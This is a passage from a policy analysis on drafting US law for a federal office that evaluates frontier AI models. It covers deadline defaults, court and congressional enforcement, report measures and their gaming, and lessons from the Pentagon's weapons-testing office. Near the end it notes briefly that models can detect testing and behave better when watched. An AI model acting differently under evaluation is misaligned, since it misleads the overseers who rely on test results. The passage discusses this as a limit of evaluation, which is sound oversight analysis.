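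The extension delays all six models by 30 days each and allows three more evaluations to be finished. That is 180 days of delay in total, or 60 for each additional evaluation. The other three models are released on day 60 without a finished evaluation. The American AI Security Act would work roughly this way if the National Security Agency (NSA) extended every late review.

### Who gains from delay

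A release rule rewards a developer that slows the review down. Sentence (10) stops the developer from withholding access at the start, but the developer could still answer questions slowly or let its servers run slowly during the tests. The American AI Security Act increases the reward, because a missed deadline would also let the developer deploy without carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The developer that expects the harshest recommendations therefore gains the most from a delay. The bill should at least require developers to carry out recommendations that arrive late.

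An official can benefit from a release rule too. If she expects an unwelcome result and knows that her superiors want the model released, she can let the deadline pass and blame a shortage of staff. That way she avoids signing a finding for or against the model.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related objection to a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations with the same default. Developers could release a model if CAISI was late, so the requirement would bind them only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A President or Congress that disliked the requirement could weaken it without repealing it, by leaving CAISI short of staff.

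A hold rule gives developers the opposite incentive. They will answer questions quickly and lobby Congress to give the office enough money. Drug companies agreed to pay fees in 1992 partly because they couldn't sell a new drug until the FDA finished reviewing it, and the fees paid for faster reviews. If AI companies can release a model even when its testing is late, they have much less reason to accept the annual fee in sentence (12).

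Congress has used this incentive before. In 1984 it told the EPA to decide which hazardous wastes companies could safely dispose of on land, and said certain kinds of disposal would become illegal if the agency missed its deadlines. Lawyers call this a "hammer provision". It gave companies that wanted to keep using those methods a reason to want the EPA to finish.

A hold rule lets the government use delay against developers. An administration that had quarreled with a developer could keep the developer's model under evaluation for months without signing an order or making a finding that a court could examine. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI suggests that this danger is real. Each week of delay would also benefit the developer's rivals and foreign developers that the law didn't cover.

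An official also has a personal reason to prolong a hold. People will blame her if she clears a model that later helps someone carry out an attack, whereas the harm from another month's delay falls on the developer and on users who don't know what they are missing.

A hold rule would also be harder to pass and could face a veto. S. 2938 comes closest to such a rule, because it bars deployment by any developer that has not complied with the Energy Department's program and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Congress.wiki.

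An extension mostly benefits the official. If she can get 30 more days just by asking, she will probably plan on 60 from the start, and reviews will bunch at day 60 instead of day 30. The condition for an extension therefore matters more than its length. MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act mentions no condition that the NSA would have to meet before extending a review.

### A rule that depends on how the developer releases the model

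Drafters can set different defaults for different models. A stricter default makes sense for models whose weights will be published, because the developer can't recall the weights if a late evaluation finds a serious problem.

Three invented sentences could replace sentence (5):

> (13) The Director may extend an evaluation once, by up to 30 days, by sending Congress and the developer a list of the remaining tests and the reason for the delay. The developer may not release the model during the extension. Days on which the developer has failed to answer a request do not count toward any deadline.
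>
> (14) If the Director has not finished when the extension ends, the developer may offer the model on computers that it controls, but may not publish the weights until the Director finishes.
>
> (15) The Director shall finish every late evaluation. The Secretary may act on a late finding in the same way as on a timely one.

The last part of (13) removes the incentive to stall, but the Director could misuse it by sending a difficult question on day 44 to pause the deadline. Limiting new requests in the final ten days would help.

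In the example with 24 reviews, three models would reach the public on day 60 without a finished evaluation, but only on the developer's servers. If evaluators found something alarming on day 80, the Secretary could still usefully order the developer to restrict the model. If they found it on day 20, the Director could send the Secretary an early finding.

Developers that publish weights would object to (14), with some justification. They would face a hold with no end date while their competitors sold access, and many researchers and small companies depend on published weights. The rule also wouldn't stop a foreign company such as Z.ai from publishing weights abroad. The law could limit the hold to 120 days for these developers, after which the Secretary must either sign a restriction that gives reasons or let the release go ahead.

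Even a model on the developer's own servers can do harm in its first week, before anyone thinks of withdrawing it. If early tests have already shown that a model has a dangerous ability, it is probably worth delaying release until the Director finishes. The case for release is much stronger when 40 days of testing have found nothing dangerous and only the write-up is late.

### A default for late rules

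The law also needs a default for when rules are late. When Congress passed a food-labeling law in 1990, it gave the FDA 24 months to issue final rules and said the agency's proposed rules would take effect if it missed that deadline. The FDA, which habitually missed deadlines, substantially met this one. But a case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions.

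The same device would suit the FRONTIER Act better than a 180-day deadline alone. The bill could require proposed rules within 180 days and make them binding after a year if the Under Secretary had not issued final ones. Developers that disliked the proposed rules would then want the Under Secretary to finish the final ones. The device would fail if the Under Secretary never proposed any rules, so the bill would also need a fallback, such as a short list of minimum requirements in the statute.

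### What Congress can do

When an official misses a deadline, members of Congress can write letters, and committees can hold hearings and issue reports. This is easier when the law names one official, but a hearing takes weeks to arrange, so it will usually happen after the model's release. A hearing also depends on the majority's interest, and a committee chair from the President's party may not want to embarrass the President's appointee.

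Congress can also withhold money. It did this in its 1988 transportation funding law, holding back part of certain offices' budgets until the agency issued a final rule. This could easily backfire with an evaluation office because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, cutting a slow agency's budget may make it slower. A Director who is late because she has ten evaluators instead of twenty should not lose two more.

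A better target is the budget of the Secretary's own office, because the Secretary can move staff to the Director and fill vacant posts. Congress could hold back 5% of that budget while more than, say, three evaluations are over 60 days late. This would quickly put pressure on the Secretary without taking money from the evaluators. If evaluations are late because of a real shortage, Congress should provide more money, using the yearly estimate in sentence (11) to decide how much.

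### What courts can do

The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by an agency's delay ask a court to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that such a suit can succeed only if the agency failed to take a discrete action that the law required. A court can't use the suit to take over the general management of a program, and it may be able to order the agency to act but not tell it what to decide.

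The wording of the mandate therefore affects whether anyone can enforce it. "The Director shall promote the safe development of AI" would be almost impossible to enforce in court. Even "shall review" may be too weak. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department began reviewing its environmental procedures for offshore drilling, and years later it still had not finished. A regulation said that agencies "shall continue to review" such procedures, but the judge in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Zinke* (2017) held that this did not clearly require the department to complete a review. Sentence (3) avoids this problem because it says the Director shall "finish" each evaluation.

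Courts disagree about what to do when an agency has plainly missed a statutory deadline. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Interior Department was late in protecting the habitat of the Rio Grande silvery minnow. It blamed a backlog from a 13-month spending freeze imposed by Congress. The Tenth Circuit ordered it to act anyway, because the statute says courts "shall" compel such action and "shall means shall". The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, takes the same view.

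Courts in Washington, D.C., weigh a missed deadline against other factors, including the agency's competing work. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA admitted that it had repeatedly missed a 180-day deadline for generic drug applications. The D.C. Circuit still refused to order the FDA to act faster. The agency was behind on every application, so an order would have moved one company to the front of the line and pushed everyone else back a place.

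An AI evaluation office with a backlog would be in the position the FDA was in. If Congress wants courts to enforce the deadline, it should tell them not to weigh the office's other work. The companies that sue first would then get their evaluations first. A developer based in San Francisco could probably choose to sue in California, where the law is more favorable to it, unless the mandate sent all cases to Washington, as the FRONTIER Act does for challenges to its emergency orders.

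Lawsuits over missed deadlines would also come mostly from developers. Under a hold rule, a developer loses money each day its model is delayed and can easily prove that harm in court. Under a release rule, the developer has no reason to sue, and the people at risk from an untested model may not be able to show the concrete injury that federal courts require. Congress could give state attorneys general or a watchdog group a right to sue, but they would still have to show such an injury.

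Court enforcement can also be too slow. When a law sets no deadline, courts often tolerate delays of two or three years. A judge once found a five-month delay unreasonable in a public health case, but even five months is longer than three consecutive 45-day evaluations. A court order is more useful for the Director's slower duties. If she failed to publish the annual report due on March 1, an order in September would still get Congress the report.

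## Deciding what the official must report

Sentence (4) of the invented mandate requires the Director to publish the dates, tests and results of every evaluation, but the only total it requires is the number of late evaluations. Most readers will look at that total and skip the details. A Director who knows this has a reason to care more about lateness than about anything else in the report.

### Why the law should fix the contents

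An official who can choose what to report can leave out a bad year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a June draft that appears to be an early text of H.R. 9363, says the Director "may" publish evaluations. It requires an annual report on the center's budget, staffing gaps and how American AI compares with foreign AI, but not on how many models the center tested.

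The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952, 2026) would require an annual report on what outside members of a consortium contributed to the center. A separate progress report would list agreements to pay the national laboratories for their help. Under either bill, the reports to Congress would be complete even if the center tested no models before their release for a whole year.

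If a law sets what the official must report and when, outsiders can tell when a report is missing. When officials told CAISI to pause its public reports in June 2026, CAISI missed no deadline, and outsiders learned about the pause from the press. If a law required a table every March 1 with a row for each release, anyone could see on March 2 that the table was late, and a gap in a published table would show that a model had not been tested.

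Fixed contents also let readers compare reports from different years. For *Government Performance Management* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 14 former officials and outside specialists about government-wide goals. Some said that changing definitions and missing baselines made it hard to compare administrations. AI testing will have this problem sooner than most government work, because a test that is hard for models in 2026 may be easy for all of them in 2028. The law should therefore specify items that can stay the same from year to year, such as how many models the Director tested and what access she had, and let her choose the tests.

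### How a measure can make the work worse

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how rewarding one part of a job can damage another. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, because the tests cover only basic skills. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test.

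Their example of a building contractor is closer to the Director's position. Homeowners rarely offer a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The economists say this is because a homeowner can't easily measure care and attention to detail, and a contractor chasing the bonus would neglect both. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, because the buyers can specify and check quality. Testing a frontier model is currently more like renovating a house, because the quality of the work is hard to check.

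In a simple version of their model, the Director divides her effort between finishing on time (t₁), which Congress can measure, and careful testing (t₂), which it can't. She gets some satisfaction, p, from each unit of either kind of work. Congress adds a reward, a, for each unit of punctuality. The reward could be praise at a hearing or a safer job. Her effort costs her:

½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂

The number c shows how much the two tasks compete. If c is zero, working on one doesn't make the other any harder. The Director keeps adding effort to each task until another unit costs her as much as she gains from it:

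t₁ + c·t₂ = p + a

t₂ + c·t₁ = p

Suppose p is 6, c is ½, a unit of careful testing is worth 3 to the public, and a unit of punctuality is worth 1.

| Reward for punctuality | Effort on punctuality | Effort on careful testing | Total effort | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

As the reward rises, the Director works harder and the public gets less. Each extra unit of punctuality displaces half a unit of careful testing, so the public gains 1 and loses 1.5. If b₁ is the value of a unit of punctuality and b₂ the value of a unit of careful testing, the best reward is:

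a = b₁ − c·b₂

Here the best reward is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so Congress shouldn't reward punctuality. If careful testing were worth only 1, it would be +0.5. This formula assumes Congress can measure punctuality exactly. If the measure is unreliable and the Director dislikes risk, any reward should be weaker.

Goal displacement is a shift of effort toward a measure and away from its purpose. Drug approvals bunch up just before their deadlines, which may be an example. More staff would probably reduce goal displacement in an AI office, because the office could then meet its deadlines without cutting as much careful testing.

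Congress needs to keep counting late evaluations, since a finding that arrives after the release may be useless. But it can also measure the careful work, even if only roughly, and it can separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. The Director could do this by having a separate team build new tests without 45-day deadlines.

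They also find that only one worker should be responsible for each task, which supports naming a single official. But they modeled employees who respond to pay, and a political appointee may care more about her reputation or her superiors' opinion of her.

### Named leaders and quarterly reviews

The closest general precedent in American law is the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, the third attempt in two decades to make federal managers use performance data. The first, the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA) of 1993, required agencies to write plans and measure their progress. The second was the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a Bush administration scorecard for individual programs. Donald Moynihan, who studies public management at Georgetown University, wrote in Government Executive (2021) that these first two efforts produced routine reports and a "passive response".

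The 2010 Act required a named leader for each performance goal that supports a government-wide priority. It also required senior officials to review data on their priority goals every quarter.

Moynihan and Alexander Kroll tested the Act's effect in a 2016 article, which the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016) describes. They used GAO surveys of federal managers from 2007 and 2012–13, before and after the Act. Managers were asked how they used performance data to measure performance, run programs, solve problems and manage employees. Moynihan and Kroll then checked whether the answers were related to three routines the Act introduced: coordinating goals across agencies, choosing a few priority goals, and holding data-driven reviews. All three were significantly associated, in the statistical sense, with greater use of data, and they found no similar association in the 2007 survey.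 Well-run reviews were also associated with more use of data than poorly run ones.

In *Tools of Control?*, Kroll and Moynihan (2021) extended the work to four surveys between 2000 and 2017 and again linked the Act to greater use of data. The Bush scorecard did worse, partly because its implementation followed a partisan pattern. Kroll and Moynihan argue that federal employees are less likely to see a reform as a political weapon when Congress puts it in a statute. That is a good reason to put the Director's report in a law rather than an executive order.

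These studies can't show that the Act caused the change. Managers described their own behavior, and those who already liked using data may have run better reviews. A statistically significant link can also be small, and a manager can use data without getting better results.

GAO's *Managing for Results* (2018) found that managers' use of data had generally not improved since 2013. But managers whose programs had more data-driven reviews again reported using data significantly more. This could be because the reviews help but reach too few managers to raise the average.

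For the AI mandate, this suggests that a regular meeting about the figures may do more good than the annual report. The Secretary and the Director could review the figures every quarter, while there is still time to move staff or press a developer for access.

Those meetings can stop, though. Of 23 agencies GAO surveyed, 20 said they held reviews at least quarterly, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Then in 2017 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) removed the priority status of existing goals. GAO found that this stopped the quarterly reviews and public progress reports on those goals until new ones were ready.

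In 2024 Congress passed another law, the Federal Agency Performance Act, which requires each agency to review progress on its strategic goals every year. GAO's other *Government Performance Management* report (2026) looked at four agencies and found that only Homeland Security had held such a review in 2025. The State Department said it had been busy restructuring, and the Treasury had worked on new goals instead. The General Services Administration said OMB had told it not to hold a review, but gave GAO no document showing this. Four agencies can't represent the whole government, but these findings suggest that a statute alone may not keep reports coming.

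The 2024 law also requires at least two leaders for each government-wide goal, one from the White House and one from an agency. GAO had recommended co-leaders to provide continuity and win agencies' support. Shared leadership makes sense for a goal like safer food, which several agencies have to work on together, but a finding on one AI model needs only one official to sign it.

### A scorecard from Congress

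Congress can also grade agencies itself. A House committee's FITARA scorecard, named after the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014, gives agencies letter grades for how they manage technology.

The former officials who spoke to GAO disagreed about such scorecards. One, who had led a government-wide goal, thought scorecards could make agencies more accountable if they captured useful data about meaningful results. Another warned that a scorecard full of irrelevant data creates work without showing whether anything has improved. GAO didn't check these opinions independently, and they don't show how much the grades changed.

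The multitask model gives a reason to be cautious about the effect of grades, because an agency can raise its grade by improving whatever the committee counts, even if its technology doesn't get better.

A letter grade would be even less useful for an AI official. The FITARA scorecard lets Congress compare many agencies, but there would be only one Director, and good punctuality could offset poor access in a single grade. Comparing developers would be more useful. If the annual table lists the access each company gave, a committee can sort it by company to see what each one refused.

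### When the report doesn't come

A statutory deadline doesn't guarantee a report. OMB must publish the government-wide goals along with the President's budget, but in 2022 it named them five months late. In 2026 the budget, due in early February, came out in April. By June OMB hadn't said which of the President's management goals were the ones the law required. It had also barely updated the government's performance website, and it didn't answer questions GAO sent in December and March.

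The House draft would make this problem worse, because its annual report is due 90 days after the President submits a budget. A budget submitted in April would delay the report until July. A fixed deadline, such as March 1, would not move if the budget were late.

OMB's guidance lets agencies leave results out of their reports in a presidential transition year if they relate to goals that no longer match the new President's priorities. According to GAO, the law contains no such exception. An AI mandate should explicitly require a new Director to report on her predecessor's evaluations, because the public may still be using the models they covered.

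The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, passed in 2022, requires agencies to send the Government Publishing Office most reports that Congress orders, and the Office posts them online. The law helps only if an agency writes the report. Agencies can also withhold material exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Both the House draft and S. 3952 would exempt information that developers supply in confidence, so the posted version could leave out much of what readers want to know.

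### Seven measures and how to game them

A useful report would contain at least these seven measures. Each needs a second piece of information alongside it, because the Director or a developer could improve the number without improving the testing.

| Measure | How someone could game it | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of covered releases tested before launch | The Director calls a new model a minor update, so it doesn't count | Every release that developers announced, with the reason for excluding any |
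| Days of access before launch | The developer provides a slow connection or a login that refuses most requests | Which items in sentence (9) the developer provided, and when |
| Access refused | The Director doesn't ask for anything she expects the developer to refuse | Every request and the developer's answer |
| Tests planned and tests run | The Director plans a few easy tests | A plan that she files before testing starts, and a list of dangers for which no valid test exists |
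| Findings acted on | The Director recommends changes that the developer was already making | How serious each finding was, and whether a new test confirmed the fix |
| Serious incidents in models that had passed | The Director writes findings so vague that no model clearly passes | "Found", "not found" or "could not tell" for each danger, with totals |
| Disagreements with developers | The Director drops a finding to avoid an argument, or starts one to look tough | The draft finding, the developer's reply and the final finding |

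The number of incidents comes closest to showing whether testing works, but it is hard to interpret. A popular model will probably have more incidents than an equally safe one that few people use, and the total may rise because developers report incidents more honestly than before. The federal government has had similar trouble with its cross-agency goals. The IBM Center for The Business of Government reports that measuring performance was the hardest part, so teams mostly tracked milestones instead. An official who reports the number of tests run and days of access would also be tracking milestones.

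"Could not tell" is often the honest answer, but it is also the safest one for the Director because no later incident can prove it wrong. If the share of "could not tell" answers rises from 10% to 40%, Congress should ask whether the tests have become too weak or the Director has become too cautious.

Congress shouldn't set a target for the number of disagreements, because a year without any could mean that the findings were obviously right or that the Director let the companies edit them. It should probably wait two years before setting targets for the other measures, so that it knows what an ordinary year looks like.

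These invented sentences would keep the measures stable and get officials to use them:

> (16) The report under sentence (4) shall give every measure in this Act, including those whose value is zero. The Director may add measures but may not remove any.
>
> (17) If the Director changes how she counts something, the next two reports shall give the result under both methods.
>
> (18) Each quarter, the Secretary and the Director shall review the measures together. The report shall list their decisions.

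### One year, two headlines

Suppose the Director's report for 2028 covers 24 releases. She finished 23 reviews on time (96%) but had full access for only 12 releases (50%).

| | Full access | Partial access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Finished on time | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Tests planned | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Tests run | 114 | 78 | 192 |
| Models with a serious incident later | 1 | 2 | 3 |

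The Commerce Department would probably announce, accurately, that 96% of the reviews were on time. But the reviews with partial access were all on time partly because the evaluators skipped 42 of the 120 tests they had planned. The only late review was one with full access. The easiest way for the Director to reach 100% next year would be to accept less access.

She could do that legally by letting the five days in sentence (10) pass whenever asking for missing items might make her late.

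A critic's headline, that the Director had full access to only half the models, would make the problem look more widespread than it was. Suppose eight of the twelve models with partial access were updates that barely counted as major modifications, and the office had tested the original versions with full access a few months earlier. Accepting less access to the updates was reasonable. The other four were new models from one company, which refused to provide a version without safeguards. The Director didn't object in time, and all four reviews went ahead. A committee that saw the full table would know which company to summon and what to ask the Director.

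A third misleading headline would be "Twice as many incidents". Two of the twelve models with partial access had a serious incident, compared with one of the twelve with full access. The headline would be accurate, but a difference of one model could easily be due to chance.

If Congress wants a single number, the best choice is probably the share of reviews that were both on time and based on full access. Here that is 11 of 24, or 46%. It is a little unfair to the Director, because it counts the eight reasonable exceptions against her. Without them the figure would be 11 of 16, or 69%. But if she could exclude any review she considered an exception, she would be tempted to exclude the embarrassing ones too. The report should give both figures and explain each exception:

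> (19) Wherever the report gives the share of evaluations finished on time, it shall also give the share finished on time with everything listed in sentence (9).

### The public part and the classified annex

Some of what the Director learns would help criminals or foreign intelligence services. The questions in a biological weapons test, the wording of a working jailbreak and the details of an unfixed flaw belong in a classified annex. But if the law doesn't limit the annex, officials could put nearly everything in it, as the secrecy around the June 2026 testing framework suggests.

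Readers can judge whether the Director did her job without secret details if they know the developer's name, the dates, the access she received and the number of tests she ran. Publishing this information would rarely help anyone carry out an attack, but it could reveal a company's plans if the model is unreleased. The Director could leave such a model out of the public table until its launch. She should still include it in the total, because otherwise its evaluation could disappear from the record if the developer cancels the release.

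Whether to make the finding itself public is harder to decide. If the Director publishes a finding that a model can help design a nerve agent, hospitals and police are warned, but criminals also learn which model to try. The Director could delay publishing that finding for up to 90 days while the developer fixes the problem. If the model's weights have been published, the developer can't recall them, so the delay mainly gives defenders time to prepare.

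Developers could also block publication, because the House draft would require their consent, as the Great American AI Act would have. S. 3952 would let the center release "aggregated, deidentified information", which would hide the fact that one company was responsible for all four refusals. And since so few companies build frontier models, readers might still guess which company a figure described, and a cautious Director might then publish nothing. The mandate should therefore state which facts don't belong to the developer:

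> (20) The public report shall give, for each evaluation, the developer, the dates, the access requested and received, the number of tests planned and run, and the finding on each danger. A developer may not prevent publication of these facts. (21) The Director may place a finding or a test detail in a classified annex only if publishing it would help someone cause serious harm. The public report shall mark each omission and state when the Director will review it. (22) The Director shall send the annex to the committees that receive the public report, and to the intelligence committees, on the same day.

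A Director could still classify a finding because it was embarrassing, and the public couldn't tell. Someone outside her office, with a security clearance and access to the annex, would have to check. But even without that check, the marks required by (21) would show Congress how much she had withheld. If the report marked 2 omissions one year and 19 the next, the committees could ask her to justify each one in a closed hearing.

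## Making the official's findings believable

People may doubt a finding because they think somebody pressed the Director to soften it, because they think her tests were too weak to detect a real danger, or because they can't check her work. Each doubt needs its own remedy. Protecting the Director from her superiors doesn't improve a bad test, and even a good test won't persuade outsiders who don't know how she ran it.

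### The Pentagon's weapons tester

American law already protects one testing official, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, from pressure. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress created the post in 1983, when lawmakers feared that the military services were testing their own weapons badly and telling Congress too little. Operational testing means trying a weapon in the field, under realistic combat conditions, with the kind of troops who will use it. The services still run these tests, but the Director approves the plans, judges the results and can send observers.

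The U.S. Code's section on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (10 U.S.C. 139) requires the President to choose the Director "solely on the basis of fitness", with the Senate's consent. The President can fire the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The Director may take her views to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and she is independent of the officials who buy weapons. She may see any record she considers necessary. She sends her annual report to the Secretary and Congress at the same time, by January 31. The military services may comment on a draft, but she decides how long they have and can issue the report without their comments.

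The same section lets her advise on developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still designing the weapon, but not take part in it. An official who had helped shape a design might be reluctant to fail it later. An AI Director could face the same conflict if her staff helped a developer build safeguards and then graded them, so she should use different people for the two jobs.

A second section, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* (10 U.S.C. 4171), governs individual weapons. The services can't begin operational tests of a major weapon until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. After the tests, she reports whether they were adequate and, as a separate question, whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon can't make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until Congress's defense committees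 have her report, which must have "precisely the same content" as the Secretary's copy. The Secretary may attach comments.

The Director has no veto, so a Secretary can order full production of a weapon even after reading that it failed its tests, but Congress will already know about the failure.

The law also bars the contractor's employees from helping conduct the tests, unless the Pentagon plans for them to operate or maintain the weapon in combat. Computer simulation alone doesn't count as an operational test. Each weapons program pays for its own tests, so cutting the Director's budget doesn't stop the testing.

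These reports have sometimes had a large effect. In 1985 the first Director reported that the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, did not adequately protect troops in simulated combat, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it that August. The law's restriction on full production had much less effect on the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024, but by then the manufacturer had already delivered roughly 1,000 aircraft under "low-rate" production.

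An AI developer could use a limited release in the same way. If the law delays only the public launch, it could sign up thousands of "trusted partners" while the Director is still testing. A mandate should therefore cap how many people can use a model before she finishes.

### What happened to the office after May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He estimated in his memo that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. In August 2026, members of the armed services committees told him in a letter, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth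 Warren (2026), that the Pentagon had still given them no analysis to justify the cuts.

The two sources differ on the size of the cut. The letter cites a fall from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026, so the office has regained some of the posts it lost.

The number of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in the same fiscal year. The cuts may not explain the whole drop. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had canceled or merged some of the programs, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight.

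The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, some in fields they didn't know. When the order interrupted a support contract, they lost access to test data for about two months. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. They warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented flaws.

This evidence comes largely from employees who have an interest in getting their colleagues back, and undocumented flaws are hard to count. Former officials disagreed from the start about how dangerous the cuts were. Some told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without making weapons less safe (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). Others said in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could get weapons to troops faster but might remove critical independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics,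 Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

Hegseth made these cuts without changing the statute, which says the Director "shall have sufficient professional staff" but gives no number. By targeting "non-statutory" functions, he also put at risk any work that Congress expected but had not written into law. One example is oversight of weapons bought through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, these programs fall outside the office's formal mandate. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 of them, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid testing.

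Congress has responded, so far with little effect. Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do her job, but according to the August letter, the Pentagon is not complying. Bloomberg's Capaccio reported that lawmakers praised the office in a nonbinding statement accompanying the defense spending bill. The statement gave the office 60 days from the law's enactment to report on how the cuts had affected testing. Defense News found that the office had not done so as of May 2026.

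The office has also become less open. It sent Congress its fiscal 2025 report on March 13, 2026 (DOT&E, 2026), six weeks after the legal deadline. On July 30, the new Director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Pentagon access card, which requires an FBI background check. The department said it restricted the reports because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into a detailed picture of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026).

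That worry is reasonable for future reports, but it is a weaker reason to hide old ones, which foreign governments have had years to copy. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still available on the Pentagon's website on August 17 to anyone with the direct links, and it posted its own copies.

At her confirmation hearing in 2025, Senator Warren had asked Henninger to promise that the office's reports would inform the public as much as possible. She answered, "Yes, Senator. To the maximum extent possible." A nominee's promise is evidently not enough. Section 139 may not be enough either, because it requires an unclassified version of the report but only tells the Director to submit it to Congress. The members who wrote to Hegseth argue that Congress always meant the public to have it. A drafter who means that should write it down:

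> (23) The Director shall send each finding, on the same day and in identical form, to the Secretary, the developer and the committees that receive the annual report. The Secretary may attach comments but may not change or delay the finding.
>
> (24) The Secretary may not end a contract that supports evaluations, or take any action that would leave the Director with fewer than twenty evaluators at work, until 60 days after sending those committees a written analysis of the effects.
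>
> (25) The Director shall keep every public report freely available online and shall deposit a copy with the Government Publishing Office.

Under (24), a Secretary can't make the cut without first sending Congress the analysis. The Pentagon made its cuts first and owed Congress the analysis afterwards, so it lost nothing by not writing one. The words "at work" also cover a hiring freeze, which could empty the office without abolishing any posts. A Secretary could still send a poor analysis and wait 60 days, but Congress would have time to object.

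### When the test is too weak

A Director with a full staff and no interference can still be wrong, because the science of testing AI models is young. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The same is true of loss of control and of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones.

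Khan was examining an OpenAI proposal under which CAISI would later develop some of these methods with the companies it tests. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but she wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over their content. Otherwise, the government would lend its authority to tests that the industry had shaped.

Most current tests measure a substitute for the real danger, as DualChem does with its written chemistry questions. The Pentagon's law avoids a similar problem because simulation alone doesn't count as an operational test under it. An AI law can't be that strict, because no responsible official would let novices try to make a nerve agent. Evaluators can watch novices attempt harmless tasks that need similar skills, but they will still have to guess how far the results apply to the dangerous ones.

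A model may also fail a test because the evaluators didn't bring out its full abilities. An attacker with better software and several months to work may get it to do what three evaluators couldn't in a week. This is a particular problem for models with published weights, since anyone can retrain them after the test.

Even a good test covers only a sample of what users will try. If evaluators attempt 100 jailbreaks and none works, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, all 100 attempts would fail by chance about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and if users made 100,000 attempts, about 3,000 would succeed. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, evaluators would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Both figures optimistically assume that attackers are no more inventive than the evaluators.

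Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety.

The value of a pass depends on how often the test catches a danger that is there. Take 100 models, 20 of which have some dangerous ability:

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models found | Models that pass | Dangerous models among those that pass |
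|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 84 | 4 (5%) |
| 40% | 8 | 92 | 12 (13%) |

An office whose tests miss more problems will report fewer of them, so the companies and the Secretary may well prefer it. The Director could estimate how often her office detects an ability by giving evaluators some models that she knows have it, without telling them which ones. These trials would take time away from testing new releases, but a few a year would show whether a pass from her office deserves much trust.

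The Pentagon's law has a useful device here, because it makes the Director give one opinion on the weapon and another on the test. An AI law could go further:

> (26) For each danger, the finding shall state whether the tests were adequate, what they found, how confident the Director is and why, and what she did not test.

A finding under (26) might read:

> We found no sign that this model could give a novice significant help in making a nerve agent. Three evaluators spent nine days on the question, with the model's safeguards removed. We are about 80% confident. We used written questions and did no laboratory work. We tested the model only in English and without connecting it to chemistry software.

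The Secretary could read this and ask for a test with chemistry software before the launch, which a one-word "pass" would have given her no reason to do.

The percentage is useful because people interpret words like "moderate" differently, and because someone can later check it. If the Director makes 100 findings at 80% confidence, about 20 should turn out to be wrong. If 40 are wrong, she is overconfident. But it will take years to learn which findings were wrong, and for some dangers nobody may ever find out.

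The list of untested dangers could turn into boilerplate, like the risk warnings in a share prospectus. A Director who lists everything that could go wrong protects herself and tells readers very little. The law could require her to say, for each gap, why she left it and how long a test would take. If "no chemistry software" appears in every finding for two years, a committee can ask why she hasn't bought any. Publishing some gaps would show attackers where to look, so those belong in the classified annex under sentence (21).

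### Checks by auditors and other laboratories

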